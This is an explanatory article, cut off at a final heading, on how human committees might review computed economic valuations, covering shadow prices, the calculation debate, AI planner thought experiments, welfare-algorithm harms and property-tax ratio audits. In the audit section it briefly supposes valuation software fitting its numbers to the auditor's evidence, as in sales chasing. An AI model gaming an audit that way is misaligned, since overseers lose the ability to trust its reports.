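# Human review committees over automated economic valuations

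## How a computed valuation decides who gets what

An automated valuation is a number that software assigns to a good, a resource, a project or a person's claim, and that is used to decide who gets what. Local tax offices use software to estimate what each house is worth and divide the tax bill accordingly. Transplant networks score patients by how urgently they need a liver. An AI planning system would extend this method by assigning values to things like a tonne of steel, a hospital bed or a place in a queue, then comparing those values to allocate resources within an agency, a sector such as health care, or a whole economy.

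A review committee is a group of people, elected, appointed or drawn by lot, with formal power over such a system's valuations. They may set its priorities, audit its numbers, hear appeals, grant exceptions or override it. No country runs its economy this way, so nobody has observed such a committee working on a national plan. But economists have argued since 1920 about whether software or officials could find the right numbers at all, and the mathematics behind that argument helps separate the numbers people choose from the numbers that follow from those choices. A plan with two products is enough to show the difference.

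### A plan for beds and buses

Suppose a city has 100 units of labour and 80 units of steel to use in a year. A hospital bed needs 2 units of labour and 1 of steel. A bus needs 1 unit of labour and 2 of steel. The city council has decided that a bed is worth 5 points and a bus 4, and the software has to find the mix of beds and buses worth the most points.

If the city makes only beds, labour runs out at 50 beds, leaving 30 units of steel idle, and the total is 250 points. If it makes only buses, steel runs out at 40 buses, leaving 60 units of labour idle, and the total is 160 points. The best plan is 40 beds and 20 buses. The beds take 80 units of labour and 40 of steel, and the buses take the remaining 20 of labour and 40 of steel. The total is 40 × 5 plus 20 × 4, or 280 points.

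Along with the plan, the software produces a shadow price for each resource, which is how much the plan's total value would rise if one more unit of that resource were available. With 3 more units of labour, the best plan becomes 42 beds and 19 buses, worth 286 points. That is a gain of 2 points per extra unit, so labour's shadow price is 2. With 3 more units of steel instead, the best plan becomes 39 beds and 22 buses, worth 283 points, so steel's shadow price is 1. The software can find these prices without running the trials by solving two equations, where L is the shadow price of labour and S is that of steel. The labour and steel used in a bed must together be worth exactly as much as the bed (2L + S = 5), and the same is true for a bus (L + 2S = 4). The only solution is L = 2 and S = 1.

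Those two prices also prove that the plan is the best. At prices of 2 and 1, the city's whole stock is worth 2 × 100 + 1 × 80 = 280 points. Each bed uses 5 points' worth of that stock and returns 5 points, and each bus uses 4 and returns 4, so no mix of the two can return more than 280.

Koopmans's Nobel lecture in economics, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975), set out the general test in four conditions. At the shadow prices, every process in use breaks even, and no process known to the planners would make a profit. Any resource the plan does not use up has a price of zero, and no resource has a negative price. The bed-and-bus plan meets all four conditions.

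The software uses the second condition to reject requests. Suppose a neighbourhood asks for a clinic that needs 3 units of labour and 3 of steel, and the council values the clinic at 8. The software rejects it because those inputs are worth 9 at the shadow prices. The arithmetic is correct, since one bed and one bus together require exactly the same inputs and are worth 9. But nobody on the council voted for the figure of 9, and the clinic's sponsors would not find it in the council's minutes.

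| Numbers in the plan | What they stand for | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | worth of a bed and of a bus | the council chose them |
| 2 and 1; 1 and 2 | labour and steel per bed; per bus | engineers estimated them |
| 100 and 80 | labour and steel available | the city counted them |
| 40 and 20 | beds and buses to make | the software derived them |
| 2 and 1 | shadow prices of labour and of steel | the software derived them |

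The 5 and the 4 are the plan's weights, the numbers in a system's goal that set how much one aim counts against another. They are on the right-hand side of both equations, so the council's judgment about beds and buses affects the shadow prices and, through them, every later decision about labour and steel. Someone who thinks 1 is too low a value for steel can dispute the weights, the engineers' estimates or the count of the stock, because the value depends on nothing else.

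A shadow price also holds only within a certain range of supplies. Labour's shadow price of 2 applies only while both labour and steel are scarce, so it does not measure what labour is worth in general. If the city had 160 units of labour, the best plan would be 80 beds and no buses. Steel would then be the only bottleneck, and a 161st unit of labour would add nothing.

### The calculation debate

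A city with two products can solve its equations by hand, but economists disagreed about whether planners could find such prices for everything at once without markets. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) argued that they could not. He accepted that consumer goods would still have rates of exchange under socialism, because people would go on swapping their rations. A beer drinker might trade away his soft drinks, for example. But the community would own the machines, mines and raw materials, and nobody would ever trade them, so they would have no money price. Without prices, he argued, planners could not tell whether to use a watercourse for electricity or to extend a coal mine, since each choice sets off a long chain of production whose costs come in different kinds of goods.

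Mises thought that prices left some things out. Someone calculating the profit on a waterworks could not include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, and Mises thought people had to weigh such things directly. The council makes this kind of judgment when it settles on 5 and 4. On this point, Mises and the planners were closer than the rest of the debate suggests.

In *Max*, Parson (2020) recounts how the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s by showing that planners could in principle reach the same result as a competitive market if they used shadow prices in place of market prices. Lange also proposed finding these prices by trial and error. Planners would announce prices, see which goods ran short and which piled up, and adjust the prices until supply met demand. His scheme was already a hybrid of planning and markets, since it left consumer goods and labour to ordinary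 markets.

Friedrich Hayek moved the argument from calculation to information in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He granted that the answer is simple enough for anyone who has all the relevant information, a given set of preferences and full knowledge of the available means. The bed-and-bus plan meets those terms because its author supplied every number. In a real economy, Hayek argued, no single mind has them all. In a passage reproduced in Econlib's *Notes on Hayek's The Use of Knowledge in Society*, he argued that statistics by their nature leave out particular circumstances of time and place, so a planner must leave some decisions to the "man on the spot". That man also needs to know how his choices fit the wider economy, and for Hayek, prices give him that information. The argument also applies to committees, which are rarely on the spot either.

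Lange's last contribution appeared in 1967, after his death. Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, quotes its best-known line: "Let us put the simultaneous equations on an electronic computer". Lange said the solution would come in under a second. His answer on computing time has held up well, but it doesn't address Hayek's complaint, because someone must still supply the equations.

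In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich was looking for the best way to combine a factory's resources, and he invented what others later called linear programming, the method that solves the bed-and-bus plan. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for him and Koopmans described shadow prices as by-products of the calculation. Kantorovich came to think them as important as the plan itself. In his prize lecture, *Mathematics in Economics*, Kantorovich (1975) called them "objectively-determined valuations" and hoped they would let a local manager judge a decision from the standpoint of the whole economy, since no centre could settle everything "up to the last nail".

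Computed valuations are objective only once somebody has fixed the goal. Koopmans described Kantorovich's 1959 book as claiming that the calculations show planners how best to attain whatever goal the planning body has set. Kantorovich acknowledged several other limits. Planners often had to construct their data because existing data contained considerable errors or were missing, as nobody had needed them before. The models described industrial production better than what consumers wanted, which made the goal itself hard to write down. Local managers answered to actual prices and official targets, regardless of the optimal valuations. These admissions carry more weight than they would from an opponent, because Kantorovich invented the method and was optimistic about its future.

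AI has revived the debate. Martinelli argues that no AI could make central planning work, because markets depend on entrepreneurs who come up with new goals, whereas a planning body equipped with AI can pursue only the goals it already has. By his demanding standard, a planner who knows that a town needs 500 cars has still failed unless each resident gets the exact car, or other purchase, they would have chosen in a free market. Martinelli also says that his argument does not apply to ordinary state intervention in a market economy. So even if he is right about whole economies, his argument does not cover an agency that allocates hospital beds or home care by computed scores.

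### Three versions of Max

Parson makes the fullest attempt to imagine an AI as economic planner. He supposes a system called Max with unlimited computing power and asks what it would have to do day to day to "run the economy". Max does not have unlimited data, which Parson treats as its main weakness. People still choose what they consume, partly because Parson thinks this liberty is too important to give up and partly because Max learns what people want from their choices. Goods are still scarce, so money and consumer prices remain. People still work, mostly in firms.

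The first version, Quantity Max, is a traditional central planner with a better computer. It sets which inputs each firm will receive, what the firm must produce, and by when. Parson rejects it because firms' managers have discretion, as well as information that Max lacks, and not because of any problem with computation. Managers can meet the quota while cutting quality, skimming off materials, mistreating workers or dumping waste. Tighter orders reduce the problem but also remove the reason for having human managers.

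Price Max gives no orders about quantities. It sets the price of everything that firms buy and sell, wages included, and lets them organise production as they like and keep the profit. A manager then gains by finding cheaper inputs or making a better product, which is what Max wants from managers anyway. In the city's terms, Quantity Max orders 40 beds and 20 buses, while Price Max announces that labour costs 2 and steel 1. (In a plan that simple, prices alone would not be enough. Beds and buses both exactly break even, so a manager would have no reason to prefer the planned mix to any other. Where costs rise as a factory nears capacity, prices do more of the work.)

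The trouble with Price Max is that setting a price from scratch requires information about the production methods, stocks and alternative uses behind every transaction, as well as what buyers want. Parson thinks much of the production information now exists, and points to large firms such as Amazon that already run big operations by algorithm. He is less sure about skills that people cannot put into words, and calls his own assumption that Price Max could manage this problem "contestable". Consumer demand is a further difficulty because people sometimes buy things that harm them, so accurate predictions of what they will buy may be poor evidence of what benefits them.

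Parson therefore prefers a third version, which he calls Pigovian Max after the kind of tax that charges people for the harm their dealings do to others. Buyer and seller settle on a price as they do now, and Max adds a tax or a subsidy before they commit. If a driver and a filling station agree on 10 for some fuel and Max estimates the damage to everyone else at 3, the driver sees 13 and decides whether to buy. Max would also subsidise goods with wide benefits, such as education or health care, and tax away the extra profit that firms earn from market power. Parson argues that market dealings already supply most of the information and leave people free to bargain, while Max corrects what markets get wrong.

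Parson acknowledges that the saving in data is smaller than it first looks. Traders who know that Max will adjust the price may game their opening bargain or put less effort into it, and some bargains go wrong because one side knows too little. Max would have to check those cases by working out the price, as Price Max does. The whole exercise is a thought experiment. Parson's objection to quantities draws on a familiar weakness of Soviet-style planning, but nobody has tried the third version at scale.

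The third version, Pigovian Max, would change a review committee's work in a way that Parson does not dwell on. Under Quantity Max or Price Max, the committee would face millions of computed numbers, many of them for goods with past prices or sales to compare. Pigovian Max leaves the market price alone and computes only an adjustment to it, which has no market price to compare. Today, estimates of the climate damage from a tonne of fuel, or of what a nurse's work is worth beyond the salary, come from surveys and indirect evidence that Parson calls crude. The committee would therefore have fewer numbers to review, but they would be the hardest ones to check. Parson describes a partial way around this, in which a political process sets a limit on a pollutant, for example, and Max computes the taxes that keep the economy within it. Who sets Max's goal is a separate and large question.

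### What exists in 2026

No system in operation resembles Max. Governments do use scores and assessed values to decide who gets what within a single agency, and some of these have done serious damage. A 2026 commentary by Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, describes several cases. Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses with algorithms to decide who qualified for home care and how much they received. People with cerebral palsy or quadriplegia suddenly lost 20 to 50% of their care, and courts eventually stopped the systems. Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion in supposed debts that a Royal Commission later judged neither fair nor legal. In the Netherlands, a self-learning system wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of childcare-benefit fraud.

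The two wrote to oppose a government plan and chose their examples to suit that purpose. The home-care algorithms computed valuations in the full sense, because their output set how much help each person received. The Dutch system instead flagged suspects, and its harm came from what officials did with the flags. In all the examples, a computed number affected people before anyone had checked it properly.

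The plan that Ramos and Stojmenova Duh opposed is the United Arab Emirates' plan to adopt agentic AI, software that carries out a series of steps without a person approving each one. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister announced in April 2026 that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to the technology within two years. The announcement referred to "autonomous execution and decision-making", and the government would judge ministers partly by how fast they adopted the technology. The cabinet approved a first list of services and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees a month later, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. In November it adopted a full strategy and a shared technical platform, according to the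 state news agency WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The targets include halving the time government operations take.

So far the agents mostly handle transactions. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) describes an Abu Dhabi service that renews certain licences before they expire, an agent in Ajman that renewed a trade licence in July, and electricity and water connections in Dubai. None of these puts a price on anything or ranks one person's claim against another's. Agents for procurement and tax auditing come closer to doing this, and the government has launched early versions of both, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*.

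In the same report, Omar Al Olama, the minister responsible for AI, said that every federal AI agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions, and that people and other AI systems continuously audit the logs. The government judged about 30% of services too risky for AI at present, and Al Olama called any decision that affects a person's livelihood "a red line". Applied as stated, that rule would keep agents out of most of a planning system's work, because allocating steel, housing or care affects livelihoods. These are officials' accounts of their own programme, and the rule will be hard to apply to tasks such as renewing a trader's licence, where only a refusal might end the trader's livelihood.

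A review committee differs from a monitoring office because it has the authority to change a result, not just read the log of what an agent did. Apart from choosing the weights, the committee can act on valuations in four ways. An audit checks many valuations at once against evidence from outside the system, as when the city compares the labour its plan allows for each bed with the hours that hospitals actually recorded. In an appeal, someone affected by a valuation challenges it. The clinic's sponsors, for example, might show that their building needs only 2 units of steel. An exception gives a different valuation to a case that people agree the formula gets wrong, while the formula stays in place for everyone else. An override replaces the system's valuation or allocation with the committee's own, as when the council orders the clinic built regardless of the shadow prices.

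## What a committee can be asked to decide: weights, models or single valuations

The sponsors of the rejected clinic have three ways to get it accepted. They can persuade the council to lower the value of buses from 4 points to 3. That changes the shadow prices, so the clinic's inputs are worth 8 instead of 9, and the clinic breaks even. They can show that the engineers underestimated the labour in a hospital bed. If a bed takes 3 units of labour, labour's shadow price falls to 1.2 and steel's rises to 1.4. The clinic's inputs are then worth 7.8, less than the 8 points the council gives it. Or they can show that their building needs only 2 units of steel, so its inputs are worth 8 at the original shadow prices.

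The committee reviews something different in each route. Marking buses down changes the weights. Correcting the estimate of the labour needed for a bed changes the model, which is everything that turns weights and data into valuations, including the estimates of what each product needs and the rules for combining them. Recounting the clinic's steel changes a single valuation.

How much a bed should count against a bus is a political question, because no measurement would show that 4 points is wrong. Any body with the authority to speak for the city can answer it. The question rarely comes up, because a council can set its weights and keep them for years.

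How much labour a hospital bed requires is a technical question. It comes up whenever hospitals change their methods or programmers change the software, and settling it takes engineers, statisticians and hospital staff. A mistake affects every decision in the city because it changes both shadow prices.

The dispute over the clinic's steel is about a fact specific to one building. The sponsors know the most about it, but they gain from a low figure. In a national plan, people could raise similar disputes about any of millions of valuations, far more than one committee could hear.

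### Five ways to divide the work

Several writers have proposed how people and a planning procedure might share these decisions, though all of their designs remain untried.

Parson puts people in charge of the weights. He argues that Max might manage without an explicit goal if it only corrected market failures such as pollution and monopoly. Once Max treats a transaction differently because one party is poor, somebody has to state how much each person's gain counts. Parson thinks four numbers would come close to settling this:

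- aversion to inequality, which sets how much extra weight the worse-off get
- a discount rate, which sets how much future outcomes count against present ones
- aversion to risk, which sets how much bad outcomes count against good ones when the future is uncertain
- the weight of material consumption against other sources of welfare, such as the state of the environment

He expects the last of these to have the most influence on the size of the economy, because production always needs some materials and energy.

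The inequality number might be used in a formula common in economics, which weights an extra dollar by 1 divided by the recipient's income raised to the power of the chosen number. An extra dollar for someone earning $10,000 then counts four times as much as one for someone earning $40,000 if the number is 1, and sixteen times as much if it is 2.

Parson thinks an agenda this short would suit a legislature, an election campaign, a jury of randomly chosen citizens, or an expert agency pursuing aims set by a legislature. He also wants people harmed by Max's decisions to get an explanation, an independent review and, where warranted, a correction or compensation, so his design doesn't leave single valuations entirely to the machine.

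*Participatory Planning* (Hahnel, 2021) sets out the yearly procedure of participatory economics, a model that Hahnel and Michael Albert have developed since 1991. Workers form councils in their workplaces, and households form them in their neighbourhoods. An Iteration Facilitation Board announces an estimated price for every category of goods, labour and natural resources. Consumer councils reply with what they want to consume, and worker councils with what they want to make and which inputs they need. The board adds up the replies, then raises the price of whatever is in short supply and lowers the price of whatever is in surplus. The councils revise their proposals, and the rounds continue until nothing is in short supply. The procedure resembles Lange's trial and error, except that the councils must also approve one another's plans.

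Councils can use the prices to test each other's proposals. A worker council's outputs should be worth at least as much as its inputs. At the shadow prices in the city's plan, a workshop that wanted 2 units of labour for each bus, twice the usual amount, would offer 4 points of benefit for 6 points of cost, and other councils would have reason to refuse. A neighbourhood's requests should cost no more than its members have earned through effort ratings from their co-workers, plus any allowances. Other councils can reject a proposal, but only the council that wrote it can change it. Hahnel also says councils may depart from the test when the numbers fail to capture something. The councils therefore review single proposals, while the board adjusts prices by a fixed rule.

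*A Planned Economy with No Central Planning Authority* (Wetzel, 2024), a review of Hahnel's book, describes participatory economics' separate procedure for pollution. Hahnel considers it naive to expect economists and scientists hired by the government to calculate the damage accurately, so the procedure lets the residents affected ban a pollutant, or issue permits for it and receive credit for the harm. If the announced price is too low, they offer fewer permits than producers want, and the price rises in the next round. Unlike Pigovian Max, this would give a review committee a price for harm that does not depend on an expert's estimate. But Hahnel thinks it would work best for local, non-lethal pollutants whose effects people understand fairly well, and some of the worst pollutants do not fit that description.

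In *Towards a New Socialism*, Cockshott and Cottrell (1993) propose central planning by computer, with labour time as the unit of account. The public would vote on broad guidelines such as the level of taxation and investment in health and education. Experts would then draw up several alternative plans, and a planning jury would choose one, according to Russell and Tremblay-Pepin's *Economic Expertise in Postcapitalist Democratic Economic Planning*. According to Equality by Lot's *Cockshott and Cottrell* (2025), the jurors would be ordinary citizens chosen by lot, because Cockshott and Cottrell regard elections as oligarchic. The jury would therefore review whole plans rather than weights or shadow prices.

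According to Wetzel, Hahnel objects that a national vote gives everyone in the country as much say over a workplace as the people who work there. He also objects that labour time leaves out the scarcity of equipment and the harm to the environment. In the city's plan, for example, a bus takes half as much labour as a bed but costs four-fifths as much at the shadow prices, because it uses twice the steel. Jurors who saw only the labour used to assemble each product would think buses much cheaper than they are.

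Pat Devine's model, negotiated coordination, relies more on negotiation among the people affected. In *Five criteria to evaluate Democratic Economic Planning models*, Tremblay-Pepin describes how a national commission would draft an investment plan and a representative assembly would adopt it. In each sector, a body representing the affected groups would then decide which production units to invest in, considering both each unit's rate of return and qualitative information. Sellers could not change shop prices, which would follow production costs.

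Daniel Saros proposes a "general catalogue" that matches what consumers want with what worker councils can produce. Russell and Tremblay-Pepin note that he first presents it as free of bureaucracy but then concedes that a Council of Scientists would have to cap the use of resources.

| Design | What people decide | What a rule or software does |
|---|---|---|
| Max | four parameters | adjusts prices |
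| Participatory economics | their own proposals, approval of other councils' proposals, long-term plans | adjusts prices between rounds |
| Computerised central planning | broad guidelines, then a choice among finished plans | balances the plan and sends output goals to workplaces |
| Negotiated coordination | the national investment plan and which units receive investment | sets prices from production costs |
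| General catalogue | what they want to consume, and limits on resource use | matches wants with capacity |

### Objections to planning by council

Participatory economics has drawn more criticism than the other designs, largely because it asks so many people to review so many proposals. In a reply to the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, Hahnel says his students most often raise the question of how much detail households would have to provide when they order in advance. The philosopher David Schweickart ridiculed the idea in a review called "Nonsense on Stilts". Hahnel answers in *Participatory Planning* that the annual plan would cover only broad categories such as shoes, and producers would work out sizes and styles during the year as they saw what people bought. This makes the plan more practical, but it also means the councils approve less than they seem to, because producers settle the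 details after the vote.

Another worry is that the rounds might never end. Computer simulations suggest the councils would reach a workable plan in five to eight rounds, which Hahnel thinks they could complete each December. Wetzel, who is sympathetic to the model, doubts people would have the patience for eight rounds and expects stopping sooner would mean more adjustments during the year. The simulations can test whether prices settle, but they give little evidence of whether people would keep attending the meetings.

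Dapprich (2024), in *Democratic Theory and Economic Planning*, questions whether the neighbourhood councils would have anything to decide. Neighbours compare the cost of a household's request with its allowance, which software could do. Letting them refuse a request within the allowance would give them power over someone else's private purchases. Otherwise, their vote would be what Dapprich calls "sham participation". He also cites Max Grünberg's objection that households cannot know a year ahead that their washing machine will break. Planners need only the total number of washing machines, which Dapprich expects machine learning to predict better than households could.

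Hahnel instead locates the councils' power in their right to write and revise their own proposals, which he considers crucial to self-management. This is a good answer for worker councils, since deciding how to organise production is a substantial power. The answer is weaker for neighbourhood councils, because households could choose their own purchases without a council.

Critics have also found decisions that the model left out. Tremblay-Pepin observes that in its early versions people took part as workers or consumers but never as citizens, so nobody could debate the direction of society as a whole. Hahnel has since added long-term plans for investment, education, the environment and infrastructure, which a national legislature or a referendum would have to approve.

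*Pluralism, Ecology and Planning (2024)* objects that the effort ratings would involve pervasive surveillance and possible humiliation. These ratings could be the most contentious numbers in the system for a review committee, because they value people's work and limit what their households can consume.

### The case for setting the weights and stopping there

Because of these objections, Dapprich would instead have citizens vote on the general procedures of planning, perhaps by referendum, and leave the daily running of the economy to institutions that carry out an algorithm. Courts would check that the institutions followed the law.

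His main example is a worker council that votes to make one of its members redundant. She can argue against the proposal, but she has only one vote, no matter how much she stands to lose. Colleagues who mildly prefer the plan, or who dislike her, can outvote her. If the council were choosing a general rule for redundancies, each member would know it might one day apply to them, and would have a reason to give everyone's interests proper weight.

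Dapprich also argues that a worker who keeps her job only through her colleagues' goodwill is not free, even if they never vote against her, because she will watch what she says and try to please them. A rule that applies equally to everyone removes that dependence. The same reasoning would apply to a planning committee that could approve or reject the clinic according to how much it liked the sponsors.

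These are good reasons not to decide individual cases by majority vote, but they don't establish that a committee should set only a few weights and leave everything else to the machine. Dapprich's own voters would also choose the procedures, which cover much of the model. Restricting a committee to weights also assumes that values separate cleanly from facts, that a few parameters can capture those values, and that voters can foresee how a weight will affect the valuations.

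### Do values and facts separate?

In the city's plan, value choices are easy to separate from technical estimates, because the council chose the 5 and the 4 and engineers estimated the rest. The two are harder to separate when the goal itself needs interpreting. Russell and Tremblay-Pepin point out that the public might vote to put environmental sustainability first without having said what would count as sustainable or which measures would be enough. Someone then has to turn the vote into numbers by choosing which variables to include and how to measure them. Those choices can favour a region, an industry or a social group, and people without training in economics may not notice. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because standard methods can carry a bias that nobody has re-examined.

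Saros's limits on resources, for example, involve a value judgment even when scientists set them and they look like findings of fact. Suppose scientists in the city cap steel at 62 units instead of 80. The best plan becomes 46 beds and 8 buses, worth 262 points, which is 18 fewer than before. Scientists can estimate what the extra 18 units of steel would do to the river or the air. Whether avoiding that damage is worth 18 points is the same kind of question as whether a bed is worth 5.

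Natural resources raise a similar problem in other designs. Devine's prices include a rent for using these resources, but Tremblay-Pepin finds no clear account of who would calculate it or how. Cockshott and Cottrell's resource rent has the same gap. Whoever set the rent on timber would influence how quickly the country cut down its forests, even if the rules described the job as technical.

The assumption holds for some questions, such as how much steel the clinic needs. But it fails for enough of the model that a committee that decided only the weights would leave important value judgments to the people who build the system. Parson acknowledges this when he warns that many technical and opaque steps lie between his four parameters and Max's daily operations.

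### Can a few parameters capture the values?

Parson keeps the list short for two reasons. People can understand and debate four numbers, and broad numbers are harder to rig for a particular company than a long list of detailed ones. Both are real advantages, but the short list requires a great deal to be settled before anyone votes.

Max would need a measure of each person's welfare, for instance. Parson suggests that everyone could have an AI assistant that learns what they want and passes on only what Max needs. The assistant would have to disregard harmful purchases, and deciding which ones count as mistakes is a value judgment that none of the four parameters covers. A council also couldn't use the parameters to say that it cares more about beds than buses, because Max would work that out from the individual measures.

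Some values may have no common measure, and *Pluralism, Ecology and Planning* argues that prices and cost-benefit analysis fail to deal with them. The waterfall that Mises thought people had to weigh directly is an example. A resident might want more electricity but refuse to give up the waterfall for any amount of it. A high weight on the waterfall cannot express this, because a large enough power station could still outweigh it. The resident needs a rule, rather than a weight, to protect the waterfall.

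Hahnel's long-term plans suggest how many such judgments an economy would need. He wants the federation of consumer councils to estimate how much people will value using the natural environment and how much they will value its mere existence. The national legislature would estimate the political benefits of more education. Each estimate mixes a forecast with a judgment about what matters, and each concerns a particular kind of investment. Four parameters seem too few, and Parson himself advises scepticism about his optimism on this point, given the stakes.

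### Can voters foresee what a weight will do?

Choosing weights is harder than it sounds, even in the city's plan. Suppose the council thinks the city has too few beds and raises the weight of a bed from 5 to 7. The best plan is still 40 beds and 20 buses. If the council then raises the weight to 9, the best plan becomes 50 beds and no buses, with 30 units of steel left unused. The council could not have predicted this from the first result. A plan with thousands of products and several ways of making each would usually change in smaller steps, but nobody could predict those steps from the weights.

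Parson's parameters have the same problem on a larger scale. With a discount rate of 1% a year, a benefit of 100 points that arrives in 50 years counts as about 61 points today. At 5%, it counts as about 9. A voter might find both rates reasonable without realising that the 5% rate makes most long-term projects look worthless.

Dapprich argues for general rules partly because people choose more fairly when they cannot tell how a rule will affect them personally. But they still need to know how it will affect people in general. Hahnel, for example, asks how anyone could vote sensibly on how much to invest without knowing how productive the investment will be.

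Part of his answer is to divide the forecasting among bodies with different knowledge and different reasons to exaggerate. For a proposed tariff, the federation of consumer councils would argue that it will cost consumers a lot, and the industry's worker councils would argue that it will raise future productivity. A ministry would weigh the two arguments and put a tariff to the legislature or a referendum. Planners would then use each annual plan to see where the forecasts had gone wrong and revise the long-term plans.

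Hahnel also has voters limit the result directly. Before anyone draws up investment plans, the present generation would choose the largest percentage by which average consumption could change from one year to the next. If it chose 2% and average consumption was 100 this year, next year's plan would have to keep it between 98 and 102, however productive investment turned out to be. Voters can judge this limit without understanding the model, because it describes what will happen to them.

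Cockshott and Cottrell's planning jury avoids the problem by comparing finished plans. Jurors could compare 40 beds and 20 buses with 50 beds and no buses without knowing which weights had produced each plan. But the experts decide which plans the jurors see. If they generated the options only by trying different weights, they would probably miss a plan for 45 beds and 10 buses, which the city has enough labour and steel to carry out. With a bus worth 4 points, the software returns the plan with 40 beds if a bed is worth slightly less than 8 points, and the plan with 50 if it is worth slightly more. At exactly 8, both plans and every mix between them score the same. A council that wanted the compromise would have to require at least 10 buses or choose the plan itself.

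## Audit: checking many valuations against outside evidence

Even after a council has settled its weights, the underlying estimates can still be wrong, and some errors don't show up when a reviewer looks at one valuation at a time. If the city's software underestimates the steel in every building by 10%, every sponsor gains, so nobody appeals. A reviewer who examined one clinic would find its estimate slightly low, which means little because some estimates will always be low and others high. Comparing several hundred estimates with the steel that builders actually used would show that nearly all of them are too low.

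An audit compares many valuations with a measure of the correct values that comes from outside the system. Property tax offices have such a measure because some of the buildings they value sell each year at prices set independently of their software.

### Ratio studies

The standard audit of property values is the ratio study. For each property that sold, an auditor divides the assessed value by the sale price. A ratio of 1.00 means the two agree. The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO) sets the profession's rules. Under the latest draft of its *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2026), the median ratio for any class of property should fall between 0.90 and 1.10.

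The median ratio can look good even when there are large errors, because they can cancel out, so auditors also calculate the coefficient of dispersion, which measures how widely the ratios vary. They average the ratios' distances from the median, divide by the median and multiply by 100. Ratios of 0.80, 1.00 and 1.20 have a median of 1.00 and an average distance of 0.133, so the coefficient is 13.3. The draft's acceptable range is 5 to 15 for houses in general and 10 to 25 for commercial property, which is harder to value.

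Neither measure shows whether an office treats cheap and expensive properties alike. The price-related differential measures this by dividing the mean ratio by the weighted mean, which is the total assessed value divided by the total sale price.

| | Sale price | Assessed value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper house | 100 | 110 | 1.10 |
| Dearer house | 500 | 450 | 0.90 |
| Both together | 600 | 560 | 0.93 |

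The mean of the two ratios is 1.00, and the weighted mean is 0.93, so the differential is about 1.07. Under the usual reading, given in Santa Fe County's *IAAO Standards*, a differential above 1.03 suggests that an office overvalues cheap property relative to expensive property, and one below 0.98 suggests the opposite. Here the median is a perfect 1.00 and the coefficient of dispersion is 10, so these valuations would pass on the first two measures. But if the two owners split a tax bill in proportion to assessed value, the owner of the cheaper house pays 19.6% of it instead of 16.7%, about 18% too much.

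The differential is biased slightly upward, and a few very expensive sales can distort it. In a worked example with 54 sales, IAAO reports a differential of 0.993, which looks acceptable. But the median ratio of the most expensive group of homes is higher than that of the cheapest group by about 49% of the overall median. The draft therefore gives most weight to a newer measure, the vertical equity indicator, which compares those two groups directly and allows a gap of up to 10%.

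An office can also look accurate through what assessors call sales chasing, which means changing the value of each property that sells to match its price and leaving the rest alone. The ratios then look excellent but don't measure accuracy for unsold properties, which is why IAAO treats an unusually low coefficient of dispersion as a warning. Auditors can avoid being misled by testing values against sales that took place after the office set them. A planning system would need the same protection, since software with prior access to the auditor's evidence can match it without valuing anything else correctly.

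IAAO warns against using ratio study statistics to judge how accurately an office has valued an individual property, because a single sale reflects one buyer and one seller. This matters in appeals, since an auditor can establish that values in a district are 20% too low without knowing whether a particular house is valued wrongly.

### The Cook County study

In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, an elected Assessor values each property, and an elected Board of Review hears appeals and can change the values. In 2024 a group of county officials commissioned an independent study of how both offices value commercial property (*Cook County Property Tax (PTAX) Reform Group Releases Study on Commercial Property*).

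*Analysis of Commercial Valuation Practice in the Cook County Property Tax System* (Myers, Cornell and Rape, 2024) reports ratio studies of values at three stages: the Assessor's first notice to owners, after appeals to the Assessor, and after appeals to the Board. The Assessor revalues a third of the county each year, so the consultants studied the 2020 revaluation of the southern suburbs, the 2021 revaluation of the city and the 2022 revaluation of the northern suburbs. For each, they used only sales from the following calendar year through the end of 2023, so that neither office could have fitted its values to most of the prices. They also adjusted the prices for market movements.

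| Median ratio of value to sale price | First notice | After appeals to the Assessor | After appeals to the Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern suburbs, 2020 | 108.67% | 100.52% | 81.37% |
| City, 2021 | 118.28% | 112.76% | 98.96% |
| Northern suburbs, 2022 | 86.63% | 80.25% | 71.79% |

The final values were too low in both suburban areas, mostly because of the Board's reductions. In the city, values had been too high, and the same Board's reductions brought them close to market value. Nobody could have learned this from individual hearings, because a reduction that looks reasonable in one case may be part of a general pattern of values falling below market.

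The overall medians also hid differences between types of property. In the southern suburbs, the first notices had an acceptable overall median of 108.67%, but the median was 126.16% for offices and 66.73% for industrial property. The coefficient of dispersion was outside the accepted range of 5 to 20 at every stage in all three areas. Such wide variation makes failure harder to prove, because auditors fail a set of valuations only if the whole margin of error lies outside the permitted range. The city's 112.76%, for example, counted as a pass. A committee that adopted this rule would need to watch for systems whose valuations vary too widely for an audit to prove failure.

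The study's findings on high- and low-value properties are milder than the county's account of them. The Reform Group said that high-value properties tended to benefit more from undervaluation. Myers and colleagues found a tilt in that direction, but it was mostly small and within the profession's limits. Their weighted means, which give more weight to higher-value properties, suggest the same tilt in two areas. The final weighted mean was below the median in the southern suburbs (75.92%) and the city (90.19%), but slightly above it in the northern suburbs (73.59%).

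The Assessor had not been checking which commercial sales were genuine market deals, so the consultants used the forms that buyers and sellers file and excluded auctions, sales between relatives and other doubtful transactions. They thought the poor sales data had probably inflated the measured variation, and they couldn't tell how much the pandemic had affected prices. Neither elected office was running ratio studies of commercial property or could produce an old one, so they had no routine way to check the values they set for some of the most expensive buildings in the country.

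### What the county did with the findings

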